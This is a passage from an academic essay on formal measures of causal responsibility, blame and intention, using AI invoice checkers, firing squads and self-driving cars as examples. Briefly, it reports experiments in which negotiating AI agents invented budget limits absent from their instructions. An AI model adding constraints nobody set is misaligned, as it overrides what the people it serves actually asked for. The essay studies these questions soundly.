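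Another complaint is that the formula counts only the fewest changes needed to make an agent decisive and ignores how many ways there are to do so. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which applies the measure to groups of agents acting under uncertainty, notes this. In Halpern's example, one voter has eight votes and another has three. Both back the winner, and both may split their votes. The smaller voter scores 1/2 because one change, splitting the eight votes suitably, would make the three decisive. The smaller voter would still score 1/2 if it had one vote and the larger had a thousand. If we instead count the ways to make the smaller voter decisive, only three of the eight other ways of casting the larger block do so, which suggests a score of 3/8.

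### What the modeller includes

Suzy's score depends on the model too. If it has variables only for the two throws and the bottle, nothing distinguishes the children and each scores 1/2. In the five-variable model Billy scores 0 and Suzy scores 1, because her throw is decisive when BH is held at its actual value of 0, so no variable has to be changed. But this requires us to imagine that Billy, whose aim is perfect, throws at an intact bottle and misses. If we rule that out as unreasonable, we have to imagine him not throwing, and Suzy scores 1/2 again. Chockler's later restatement of the definition, taken literally, counts the variables we hold fixed as well as those we change, which would give her 1/2 in the larger model whether or not we rule out the miss.

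In the invoice case, the manager who chose the two-approval rule has no score until the model includes a variable for the number of approvals required, which was actually 2. If the manager could have chosen 3, the choice of 2 scores 1/2, the same as each checker, because a single checker's refusal would have made that choice decisive. If the software allowed only 1 or 2, the manager scores 0, since loosening the rule could not have stopped the payment. The manager's score therefore depends on whether 3 was an option, even though nobody chose it.

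Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, found the same problem in a pollution case. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river and company B dumps 60, and 80 is enough to kill the fish. Under the earlier versions of the definition, B is a cause if A could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms, but not if A's only options were 100 and nothing. Halpern doubts that B's status as a cause should depend on what A could have dumped, though he isn't sure what the right answer is.

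Voting produces an even stranger result. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, B's two supporters are not causes of A's victory. They become causes if a third candidate is on the ballot, even one who gets no votes. If eight of A's supporters had switched to the third candidate, A would have led that candidate by only 9 votes to 8, and a switch by either of B's supporters would then have produced a tie. Chockler and Halpern's formula would give each of B's supporters a score of 1/9 for A's victory.

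Halpern's 2015 version removes results like this by letting us change only the suspected cause, though we may hold other variables at their actual values. In the invoice case at 3–0, no single approval is then a cause of the payment, but any two approvals together are. Beckers points out that we can recover individual causes by counting each member of such a group as a cause, as Halpern repeatedly suggests.

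The choice of variables still matters. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned it down. Under the 2015 version, the two together are the cause. Now suppose we add a variable that is 1 when the match is dropped and there is no lightning, and the forest burns if lightning strikes or this variable is 1. The equations still predict a fire in the same cases, but the lightning alone is now the cause, and the arsonist's match is no longer part of it.

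Halpern defends this result by arguing that someone who adds only that variable just cares whether lightning caused the fire. That might suit an insurer whose policy covers lightning, but the arsonist's lawyer would choose the same model. Halpern accepts that there may not be one right model, and he sees an advantage in making people argue openly about which model represents the case better. He may be right, but two investigators who agree about every event and every formula can still produce different scores by choosing different models.

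### What counts as normal

An assassin has poison ready but decides not to put it in his victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee, and the victim drinks it and lives. Most people would deny that the antidote saved him. Yet this case has the same equations as the forest fire. The victim lives if the assassin holds back or the bodyguard acts, just as the forest burns if lightning strikes or the match drops. If we had only the equations, we would have to treat the antidote and the match alike.

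In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock therefore add a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are, and call the result an extended causal model. We may use an imagined situation to establish a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. For the antidote to count as a cause, we would have to imagine poison in the coffee and no antidote. Poisoning people is abnormal, but so is putting antidotes in coffee, so we can't compare how normal the two situations are, and the antidote is not a cause. An earlier version, *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), gave every situation a numerical rank, so any two situations could be compared.

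The same device explains why we blame a sick patient's own doctor for failing to treat him, but not the other 99 doctors in the hospital, who didn't treat him either. Doctors normally treat the patients assigned to them and not other doctors' patients.

"Normal" can mean frequent or in keeping with a norm, such as a moral principle, a law, a company policy or a standard for how a machine should work. Halpern and Hitchcock allow all of these. They argue that people move easily between the two meanings, and they cite experiments in which people are more likely to call an act a cause if it breaks a norm.

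In the invoice case, the two meanings of "normal" give different scores. To show that the first checker's approval was a cause at 3–0, we have to imagine that checker and one other refusing the invoice. Checkers are supposed to refuse false invoices, so if "normal" means what is supposed to happen, the imagined situation is more normal than the actual one, and every checker keeps its score of 1/2. But if "normal" means frequent, and these checkers hardly ever refuse anything, the imagined situation is less normal than the actual one, so we may not use it and every checker scores 0. Under this second meaning, the more habitually the checkers approve invoices, the easier it becomes to say that none of them caused the payment.

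Halpern and Hitchcock expected readers to worry that this makes causation subjective and value-laden. They reply that there is an objectively correct set of equations once we have chosen suitable variables, but that actual causation is "the wrong place to look for objectivity". They see nothing improper in letting norms affect actual causation, because we use it after the event to decide who or what to hold responsible. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) makes the same division and calls the causal model the "objective core" of causation.

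This answer concedes a good deal, because the equations describe a structural state, but a degree of responsibility that depends on moral rules about what is normal does not. Halpern also admits that a modeller could make any causal claim false by ranking the actual situation above all the alternatives that would support it. He replies that people have to defend their rankings and that the law often supplies a standard. For instance, a seat belt that broke in a crash could count as a cause of a death if it was weaker than the law required, but not if it met the legal standard and the crash was unusually violent. An investigator could avoid norms by leaving out the ranking, but would then have to either accept that the antidote saved the victim or find different variables.

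### Whether causation comes in degrees

For Chockler and Halpern, an event either is a cause or isn't, and the score describes how far it was from being decisive. A score of 1/2 therefore doesn't mean that a checker half-caused the payment. Halpern and Hitchcock do grade causes, counting one event as more of a cause than another if the situation that shows it to be a cause is more normal. Philosophers dispute whether causation itself has degrees.

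Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees argued in 2009 that causation comes in degrees. They used a test from legal theory, which counts an event as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. This means that some group of actual events was enough to produce the outcome, but wouldn't have been enough without that event. An event can be necessary to more than one such group, and they proposed that the more groups it is necessary to, the greater its causal contribution.

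Suppose three checkers vote on an invoice. One has two votes, the others have one each, and payment needs three votes. If all of them approve, the smallest sufficient groups are the two-vote checker with either of the others. Its approval is necessary in both groups, while each of the others is necessary in only one, so it contributed more. The degree of responsibility gives the same ranking, with 1 for the two-vote checker and 1/2 for each of the others.

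Halpern objects that the legal test doesn't define "sufficient". If Claire poisons Pamela's tea, and David shoots Pamela dead before the poison works, the poisoned tea still looks sufficient for her death, so the test would wrongly count Claire as a cause. This is a problem for any measure that counts sufficient groups, because we have to know which groups to count. But it is a reason to define sufficiency more carefully, perhaps with a causal model, rather than to reject degrees of responsibility.

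Alex Kaiserman also defends degrees of causal contribution. Events often cause an outcome together, and he thinks each can contribute more or less to it, even if being a cause is all or nothing. He applied this idea to the law of compensation, arguing that defendants should be liable for a loss only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to it, because compensation exists to correct the wrong they have done to the victim.

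Carolina Sartorio rejects degrees of causation. In debates about war, some philosophers hold that the more someone contributes to an unjust threat, the more harm others may do to that person to stop it. Sartorio argued in 2020 that this view rests on an illusion. She holds that an event either is a cause or isn't, and that when one cause looks bigger than another, we are noticing some other difference between them.

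An example from Chockler and Halpern helps to test these positions. One person leaves 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another leaves 100, and the porch, which can bear 999 pounds, collapses. Many people feel that the first person is more responsible. Chockler and Halpern suggest capturing this by giving the variables weights, but with these numbers their method fails to do this. Removing either load would have saved the porch without any other change, so both people score 1, with or without weights. (They report an unweighted score of 1/2 each, which seems to be a slip.) The weights would separate the two only if either load could have collapsed the porch by itself. If the porch could bear only 99 pounds, for example, the scores would be 0.9 and 0.1.

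Someone who believes in degrees of causation can say that the 900 pounds contributed nine times as much to the collapse. A follower of Sartorio can agree that the first person left nine times as much garbage, but answer that it took both loads to cause the single collapse. That answer seems right when the outcome is all or nothing. If each pound had cracked another board, we could divide the damage by weight, but then each person would have caused different damage, and Sartorio has no reason to deny that.

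An investigator can calculate 1/(k+1) whoever is right, because the model determines how close an act came to being decisive. But if Sartorio is right, the investigator can't justify charging one person more than the other by saying that he was more of a cause. If Kaiserman is right, the investigator needs a different measure, because this one gives both people the same score.

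## Adding what the agent knew and intended

The scientist who stumbles because of the fly and the terrorist who drops the same tube on purpose both have a degree of responsibility of 1 for the deaths, because in each case the deaths depended on the agent dropping the tube. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two cases by adding probabilities to the causal model to represent what the agent knew, and utilities (numbers for how much the agent wants each result) to represent what it was trying to achieve. Software can store both. If that is enough for knowledge and intention, a measure could take account of them without anyone having to establish that the agent has a mind.

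### Averaging over what the agent didn't know

Chockler and Halpern add only the probabilities. To find an agent's degree of blame, they list the situations it considered possible before it acted, work out the act's degree of responsibility in each, and average the results, weighted by each situation's probability.

Their example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One has live bullets, the other nine have blanks, and none of them knows who has which. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But before firing, each had a one in ten chance of being the killer, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0, which is 1/10.

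This number depends on what the marksmen believe, even though whoever loaded the rifles could calculate it without interviewing them. It is correct only for marksmen who know how the rifles were loaded and nothing more. A marksman who had secretly checked his own bullets would have a degree of blame of 1 or 0. One who believed that the whole squad had blanks would have a degree of 0, even if he fired the fatal shot.

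In the invoice case, suppose a checker approves the invoice knowing that it is false, and expects each of the other two to approve it with probability 0.1. There is a 0.18 chance that exactly one of them does, in which case the checker's approval is decisive and its degree of responsibility is 1. There is a 0.01 chance that both do, in which case its degree of responsibility is 1/2. If neither does, the firm doesn't pay. The checker's degree of blame is therefore 0.18 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/2, or 0.185. If it expects each of the others to approve with probability 0.9, the chance that exactly one does is still 0.18, but the chance that both do rises to 0.81, so its degree of blame is 0.585.

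### Comparing the act with the alternatives

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts instead from how much the act raised the probability of the outcome. When the others are strict (0.1), the false invoice has a 0.19 chance of being paid if the agent approves it and a 0.01 chance if the agent refuses, a difference of 0.18. When they are lax (0.9), the chances are 0.99 and 0.81, again a difference of 0.18.

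So the degree of blame is about three times as high for a checker with lax colleagues as for one with strict colleagues, while the probability difference is the same for both. The measures differ in how they treat the case where all three checkers approve. The degree of blame counts the checker's approval for half, while the probability difference counts it for nothing, because a refusal would not have stopped the payment. People who think that having careless colleagues is no excuse will prefer the degree of blame, and those who think blame should depend on the difference the agent could have made will prefer the probability difference.

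Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also take account of what the alternative would have cost. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and did nothing. Bob's choice raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but we don't usually blame people for declining to die. The degree of blameworthiness therefore shrinks as the alternative becomes more expensive:

blameworthiness = rise in the outcome's probability × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

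If the agent had several alternatives, we use the one that gives the highest figure. An alternative that costs no more than the act has an extra cost of 0. N is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and the larger it is, the less the cost matters. Suppose refusing an invoice costs the checker 2 units more than approving it, perhaps because a refusal requires a written explanation. If N is 10, then 0.18 becomes 0.18 × 8/10, or 0.144.

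| Probability that each of the other checkers approves | Degree of blame | Blameworthiness, ignoring cost | Blameworthiness, with N = 10 and an extra cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.185 | 0.18 | 0.144 |
| 0.9 | 0.585 | 0.18 | 0.144 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The causal model does not determine N. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation. Raising N from 2.5 to 100 raises the checker's blameworthiness from 0.036 to about 0.176, even though the checker, the invoice and the cost of refusing stay the same. The modeller also has some choice over which features of an act count as costs.

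The last row of the table is awkward because no checker is blameworthy for the payment if each is certain that the others will approve. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept such results. In their version of Frankfurt's thought experiment, Jones poisons Smith, but Black would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith if Jones hadn't poisoned him. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness for the death is 0, even though he meant to kill Smith. They compare Jones to someone who votes for a candidate whom the army would have installed anyway. They add that nobody could be certain the army would succeed. That makes the result less alarming in practice but doesn't show that it is right.

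### Whose probabilities count

These calculations assume that the checker knows the invoice is false. A checker that hadn't looked at the purchase order might have put the chance of that at 5 per cent. On that estimate, its approval raised the probability of a false payment by 0.05 × 0.18, or 0.009, which makes it almost blameless. If looking at the purchase order would have raised its estimate to 90 per cent, the increase would be 0.9 × 0.18, or 0.162, eighteen times as high.

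Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a doctor in the same position. He honestly believes a drug is harmless and gives it to a patient with a heart condition, who dies. The literature he had received warned about such patients, but he was too lazy to read it. They would use the probabilities he should have had, and would do the same for a driver who has had several beers, thinks an accident unlikely and runs over a pedestrian. Their formula works with whatever probabilities we supply, so we first have to decide what the doctor ought to have read, which depends on the duties of doctors.

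The epistemic condition is the requirement that a responsible party knew, or should have known, what it was doing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* illustrates a disagreement about this condition with a pilot who starts to take off without noticing that the gust lock, which holds the plane's control surfaces still on the ground, is engaged. Volitionists such as Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy think she is blameworthy only if her ignorance goes back to an earlier choice that she consciously believed was wrong, such as skipping the pre-flight checklist. If she skipped the checklist without thinking, we have to look for an even earlier choice of this kind. Zimmerman and Levy think such choices are rarer than most people suppose, and conclude that much ordinary blame is mistaken. Rosen doubts that we can tell when someone has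 made one, because other people's minds, and to some extent our own, are opaque to us.

Others require less. Philip Robichaud argues that a driver whose brake lights fail can be to blame for the crash even if she had thought only that it would be good to check them. Capacitarians, who base responsibility on the capacity for awareness, don't require even that thought. Fernando Rudy-Hiller holds that people who are unaware of a fact are blameworthy for what they do if they should and could have been aware of it, and had a fair opportunity to be. This explains why we might blame a man who burns the house down by forgetting to turn off the stove, even if he had never forgotten before and had never thought to take extra care.

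A probability is a poor substitute for what the volitionists want, because a program can store the number 0.9 without any conscious thought. It suits the capacitarian view much better. An auditor could give the checker the purchase order and see whether its estimate changed. A change would be evidence that the checker could have known. But if the firm never supplied purchase orders, the checker had no fair opportunity to find out. The auditor therefore needs to know what the checker's job was and what it would be fair to expect of it, but doesn't need to establish that it is conscious.

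### A test of intention

Blameworthiness in this sense does not depend on intention. Someone who pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it kills one man is fully blameworthy for that man's death, even though they meant to save the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define intention separately, using the agent's utilities.

An agent intended an act if it had at least one alternative and expected this act to turn out at least as well, by its own utilities, as any other. An epileptic doesn't intend a seizure, because they have no alternative. Nor did the scientist intend to drop the tube if, once the fly was in her eye, she could do nothing else.

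The basic test of whether an agent intended an outcome is whether they would still have acted if the act had made no difference to that outcome. Louis plants a bomb at the table where Sibella is having lunch with his cousin Rufus, who stands between Louis and an inheritance. Louis would not plant the bomb if it could not affect whether Rufus died, but he would still plant it if it could not affect Sibella. So he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella. By the same test, the terrorist intends her colleagues' deaths, since she would have no reason to drop the tube if it made no difference to whether they died.

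This simple version fails if Louis wants both of them dead. He would plant the bomb for Sibella's sake even if it could not affect Rufus, and for Rufus's sake even if it could not affect Sibella, so he would seem to intend neither death. The full definition therefore considers groups of outcomes. An agent intends to affect an outcome by doing *a* if the outcome belongs to a group that meets two conditions:

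- Once we fix the whole group at the values *a* would give it, some alternative is at least as good for the agent as *a*.
- No smaller part of the group would be enough to make this true.

If both deaths were fixed, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb. Fixing only one death would not remove that reason, so he intends both. Under a further clause, the result an agent intends is the one it likes best among those it considers possible. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung, and whose patient dies, intended to affect whether the patient lived, but the result she intended was a cure.

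Now imagine two invoice checkers. The first gets a utility of 1 for clearing an invoice from its queue, which it can do only by approving the invoice, and 0 for payment. It would approve the invoice even if its decision could not affect the payment, so it doesn't intend the payment. The second gets a utility of 5 for payment and a small negative utility for approving. It would not approve the invoice if its decision could not affect the payment, so it does intend the payment. Both approve the same false invoice, and the firm's payment log would be the same in either case.

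The result also depends on which alternatives we compare with the act. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If we compare taking it with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If we compare it with taking another job that pays the same and would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing the act with doing nothing, with what people expected or with the morally right choice. They admit that people may disagree about which comparison is right.

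Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on the choice of variables. In a variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the side track. If the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it has a single variable for both, that person intends his death.

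Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't combine intention and blameworthiness into a single score, because they aren't sure how to. An investigator using their definitions would get a number for blameworthiness and a separate finding about intention, but no rule for how much the finding should add to the number.

### Beckers's definition for AI systems

Beckers wanted a definition that needs only a minimal notion of agency, so that it can apply to current AI systems and they can use it themselves. The definition has conditions for control, causation and knowledge, but none for intention.

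The control condition is met whenever the system's program runs correctly, so a checker that approves a false invoice because its program works as written has control over that approval. This condition avoids the problem of free will by stipulation, and it requires much less than Fischer and Ravizza do, since a program can run correctly without recognising any reasons.

Beckers's definition of causation builds on the test of a necessary element in a sufficient set. The act must lead to the outcome through a chain of such elements, and there must be an alternative act that would not have led to it by the same route. Beckers departs from Halpern's 2015 definition partly because of a case in which a gang leader orders his men to join him in shooting someone. They all fire, and any one shot would have killed the victim. Under Halpern's definition only the leader is a cause, because the others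 would not have fired if he hadn't. Under Beckers's definition the men are causes too, which is surely right if we want to hold them responsible.

The knowledge condition combines two earlier ones. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look at whether the agent raised the probability of the outcome. Braham and van Hees look at whether the agent raised the probability that its own act would cause the outcome. The two conditions usually give the same verdict, but they differ in Beckers's example of a bomb with two switches and an unusual set of detonators. An assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that his accomplice will turn on the first switch, which would set off the bomb. By turning on the second himself, he makes the explosion certain. But because of the wiring, he also lowers from 0.6 to 0.4 the probability that his own choice will be a cause of the explosion. Under Braham and van Hees's condition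 he would not be responsible, which is absurd.

Beckers therefore gives priority to the probability of the outcome and uses the probability of causing it only to break ties. The tie-breaker applies to a firing squad in which each member is sure the others will shoot and kill the victim. None of them could have changed the probability of death, but each could have avoided being one of its causes, so each is responsible. By the same reasoning, the three checkers are responsible for the payment even if each was certain the others would approve.

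The definition uses the agent's own probabilities, which is a weakness. Taken literally, it clears the lazy doctor, who thought the drug was harmless. It would also clear any AI system that never estimated the risk, so a developer could keep a system from counting as responsible by leaving the estimate out. We could substitute the probabilities the system should have had, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do, but then the definition would depend on the system's duties as well as its beliefs.

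Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, different from Chockler and Halpern's. It adds the rise in the outcome's probability to α times the rise in the probability of causing it, where α is a weight that Beckers leaves unspecified. This gives 0.18 + 0.19α for a checker with strict colleagues and 0.18 + 0.99α for one with lax colleagues. If α is 0.5, the scores are 0.275 and 0.675. If α is 1, the second score is 1.17, so scores can exceed 1.

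Applying the definition to machines is a fairly modest claim, because Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame. Blame would also require an account of harm and possibly of intention, and Beckers leaves both for future work.

### Intention as a legal tool

Courts have had to judge intentions they can't observe for much longer than computer scientists have. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 draft article, argue that intent in law has never been simply a description of someone's inner state. When a man named Zehmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed he had been joking, a Virginia court held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing their employees' knowledge and intentions to them.

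Gervais and Nay would extend this approach to AI. They say an AI system is not a legal person, but they treat whether the law should count its conduct as intentional for a particular purpose as a separate question. They propose five factors for deciding it: how far the system acts on its own initiative, whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. The same conduct might count as intentional in a negligence or product-liability case but not in a criminal one. They reject the idea of a guilty mind in a machine, because punishment makes sense only for something that can be blamed. They leave responsibility with the people and firms that build and deploy the system.

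Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build a working server while the environment produced missing files, permission errors and other failures. In 50 trials, it sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They always reached agreement, and they invented budget limits that weren't in their instructions. The agents adapted, but sticking to a goal is weak evidence of intention when the goal is the only task in the instructions. Gervais and Nay say that the trials cover only selected conditions. They also report that Claude Code, an AI coding tool, designed and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation with little human steering, which is another reason for caution.

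The last two factors show that this doesn't measure intention. A chatbot doesn't become more purposeful when its users are children or when engineers can't explain its output. These circumstances are reasons for a court to treat its conduct as intentional, whatever is going on inside it. Gervais and Nay would agree, since they regard intent as a tool for allocating responsibility. But an investigator can't then use the finding of intent as independent evidence of who should be responsible.

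### Whether an assigned utility is an intention

We changed a checker's intention by writing down different utilities, without altering its code. This suggests an objection to the formal approach, because if the modeller supplies the utilities, it looks as though the modeller supplies the intention too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that agents don't "have" complete probabilities and utilities, and that constructing them takes a good deal of work. The philosopher John Searle argued more generally that computer systems have at most derived intentionality, meaning that whatever their states seem to be about comes from the people who designed them.

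Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, can reply with Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we explain a complex system's behaviour by its goals and reasons because a mechanical description would be unmanageable. On this view, a utility function is a testable hypothesis about how the system behaves. We could tell each checker that the firm will pay the invoice whatever the checker decides. A checker whose goal is the payment should then stop approving, while one whose goal is a clear queue should carry on. We can also repeat the experiment on identical copies of the software, which a court cannot do with a defendant.

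Running the experiment answers the charge that the modeller can write down anything. It doesn't always identify a single goal, because a checker that keeps approving may have the goal of clearing its queue or may not have believed what we told it. It also won't persuade Searle, who could accept every result and still say that the goal belongs to the designers.

Gervais and Nay reply that Searle's distinction matters little in law, since a corporation's intent is also derived. This is a fair point about legal practice, but a corporation's intent derives from employees who have intentions of their own. In the invoice case, everyone who built the checkers may have wanted them to catch false invoices, so there may be no human intention to pay one that the checkers' intention could derive from.

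If the functionalists are right, intention can be measured from behaviour, but a measure of blame that uses that measurement still appeals to intention. Their success would therefore support the middle claim less than it seems to. Beckers's definition leaves out intention, but it doesn't measure blame.

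## Dividing responsibility among several agents

The firm that paid the false invoice might want to recover its £9,000 from the three checkers' suppliers. It can't work out how much each supplier should pay from the measures described so far, because the scores are not shares. To divide responsibility for something several agents did together, we have to decide what kind of involvement counts and whether the shares must add up to the whole.

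### Kinds of involvement

*On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) uses three kinds of causal responsibility from *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023). Suppose something happened that the agents could have avoided by acting together.

- An agent is actively responsible if, given what it did, the others could not have prevented the outcome.
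- It is passively responsible if, given what the others did, it could have prevented the outcome by acting differently.
- It is contributively responsible if it belonged to a group whose actions guaranteed the outcome, and the actions of the rest of that group would not have done so.

None of these definitions refers to what the agent knew or wanted. Passive responsibility is the lawyers' but-for test, and contributive responsibility is the test of a necessary element in a sufficient set. Parker, Grandi and Lorini added the contributive kind because the other two can fail when an outcome has more causes than necessary. Their example is a heavy car that takes two agents to push.

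The invoice case has the same structure. When all three checkers approve, none is actively responsible, because the other two could still have stopped the payment by refusing. None is passively responsible either, because if it had refused, the other two approvals would have been enough. But each is contributively responsible, because it belongs to a pair whose approvals guarantee payment, and one approval alone does not. If the vote had been 2–1, both approvers would have been passively and contributively responsible, and the checker that refused would not have been responsible in any of these ways.

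The result also depends on how many approvals the firm requires, even if the votes stay the same.

| Approvals required, when all three checkers approve | Actively responsible | Passively responsible | Contributively responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each checker | None | Each checker |
| 2 | None | None | Each checker |
| 3 | None | Each checker | Each checker |

### Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

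So under the two-approval rule, the payment was avoidable, but nobody was actively or passively responsible for it. An avoidable outcome for which no individual is responsible is called a responsibility void. A void can arise from how votes combine, even when the checkers are predictable or the voters are a committee of people, whereas Matthias's responsibility gap depends on unpredictable machines.

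The firm could avoid the void by requiring either all three approvals or only one. If it required all three, any checker could have stopped the payment, so each would be passively responsible for it. If all three wrongly refused a genuine invoice, each would be actively responsible, because one refusal is enough to block payment. If the firm required only one approval, each checker would be actively responsible for a unanimous payment and passively responsible for a unanimous refusal. However, one mistaken refusal would hold up a genuine payment under the first rule, and one mistaken approval would release a false payment under the second. The firm might sensibly keep the two-approval rule, which still gives the right result when one checker makes a mistake, even if it sometimes leaves no individual responsible.

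If only passive responsibility counts, there is still a void under either rule. Each checker is passively responsible for a unanimous payment only if the rule requires everyone's approval, and for a unanimous refusal only if it requires just one approval. With two or more checkers, no threshold meets both conditions.

Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, suggest using a responsibility measure to look for voids before a system is deployed. The result will depend on the kind of responsibility measured. Parker, Grandi and Lorini call contributive responsibility "complete". To see why, we can start with everyone's actions, which together guaranteed the outcome, and remove the agents one at a time. If the outcome was avoidable, at some point the remaining actions no longer guarantee it, and the agent just removed is contributively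 responsible. So there are no voids of this kind, but only because the standard is so easy to meet. At 3–0, the measure only lists the checkers that approved.

### Counting what could have happened

*Measuring Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2024) assigns degrees to these kinds of responsibility by comparing sets of histories, the different courses that events could take. An agent's degree of active responsibility is the fraction of histories with the outcome in which the agent does what it actually did. If the outcome was unavoidable, the degree is 0.

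The three checkers can vote in eight ways, and four of these lead to payment. The first checker approves in three of those four, so its degree of active responsibility is 3/4. This is peculiar, because the checker is not actively responsible at all by the yes-or-no definition. Its degree of passive responsibility is 0, and its degree of contributive responsibility, which averages over the groups it could belong to, is 7/16.

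This way of counting is called the proportional measure. The probabilistic measure weights each history by its probability. That suits uncertain systems, but over a long run the probability of almost any demanding pattern falls towards 0. Suppose two players each choose between two moves at random, round after round. The probability that they match in every round tends to 0. So does the probability that they never match a hundred times in a row, although that is far easier to achieve.

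Mu and Oren's third measure, entropy, deals with this by counting the bits of freedom the players have left per round. Two players with two moves each have four combinations, which is 2 bits. If they must match every time, they have two combinations left, or 1 bit. If they need only one mismatch every hundred rounds, they keep about 1.99 bits.

Mu and Oren compare the measures on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. The players get a reward if both cooperate and a fine if both defect, and a player who cooperates alone gets a separate negative payoff. Each player cooperates with probability 3/4. Mu and Oren examine the outcome in which, within a set number of rounds, either both players cooperate or the second cooperates alone. They ask how actively responsible the first player is if it defects in the final round while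 the second cooperates.

The proportional measure gives 1/2 and the probabilistic measure gives 1/4, however many rounds there are. The entropy measure, calculated with Mu and Oren's formula, rises from about 0.63 for one round to about 0.97 for twenty. Mu and Oren think this rise fits our intuitions, because more rounds make the outcome easier to reach. They see the disagreement among the measures as a sign that different measures suit different purposes.

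"Both cooperate or the second cooperates alone" means that the second player cooperates. The first player's moves make no difference to whether that happens, so by any ordinary standard it has no responsibility for it. The first player gets 1/2 because it defects in half of the combinations in which the second cooperates, and 1/4 because it defects a quarter of the time. These figures reflect how often the first player's move coincides with the outcome, and a measure of causal responsibility ought to exclude such coincidences.

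### Shares that add up

None of these degrees solves the firm's problem, since three contributive degrees of 7/16 add up to more than 1. Researchers who want shares usually turn to the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), it was originally meant to divide a financial surplus fairly among the producers who jointly created it.

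To calculate it, we imagine the parties joining one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each adds. The three checkers can join in six orders. In each order, the second approval secures the payment, and the first and third add nothing. Each checker joins second in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3, or £3,000 of the bill. If the vote had been 2–1, each approver would have got 1/2 and the checker that refused would have got nothing.

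This calculation rests on several axioms, each of which is a claim about how to share responsibility. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole, which assumes that the total is fixed and that no one who should get a share has been left out. Symmetry gives equal shares to parties with the same effect on the outcome, so a checker that knew the invoice was false gets the same share as one that made an honest mistake. The null player axiom gives nothing to a party that makes no difference. Additivity says that when two games are combined, a party's share is the sum of its shares in each, so repeated carelessness can't count as worse than the sum of the separate lapses.

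Only one way of dividing the total satisfies these axioms, which protects the firm from the charge that it picked a formula to suit itself. The axioms are reasonable for sharing profits among partners, who may not care what anyone intended, but we need a further argument that they are also reasonable for dividing blame or compensation.

Each party's share also depends on who is counted. Suppose the firm adds the manager, who chose the two-approval rule and could have required three. The payment is then secure once any three of the four parties have played their part, so each gets 1/4 of the responsibility and each supplier's bill drops to £2,250. If the manager could only have chosen one or two approvals, the manager gets none and each supplier's bill returns to £3,000. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, apply the Shapley value to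 one forward-looking and two backward-looking notions of responsibility. They say that, exceptional cases aside, the result measures a player's responsibility relative to others in the same game, and they don't intend the values to be compared across kinds of responsibility or across models.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the method to situations involving chance. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If each car had braked, the first would have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second a 0.6 chance.

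To work out what each car contributed, Mu and Najib fix the behaviour of some of the cars and assume that the others do whatever would make a crash least likely. If neither car brakes, a crash is certain. If only the first drives on, the probability is 0.6, because the second may slide into it. If only the second drives on, the probability is 0.2, and if both brake it is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. There are two orders to average over, so the shares are:

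- first car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88. The other 0.12 goes to nobody, because that risk would have remained even if both cars had been driven as safely as possible. This is better than forcing the shares to add up to 1, since some of the danger came from the snow.

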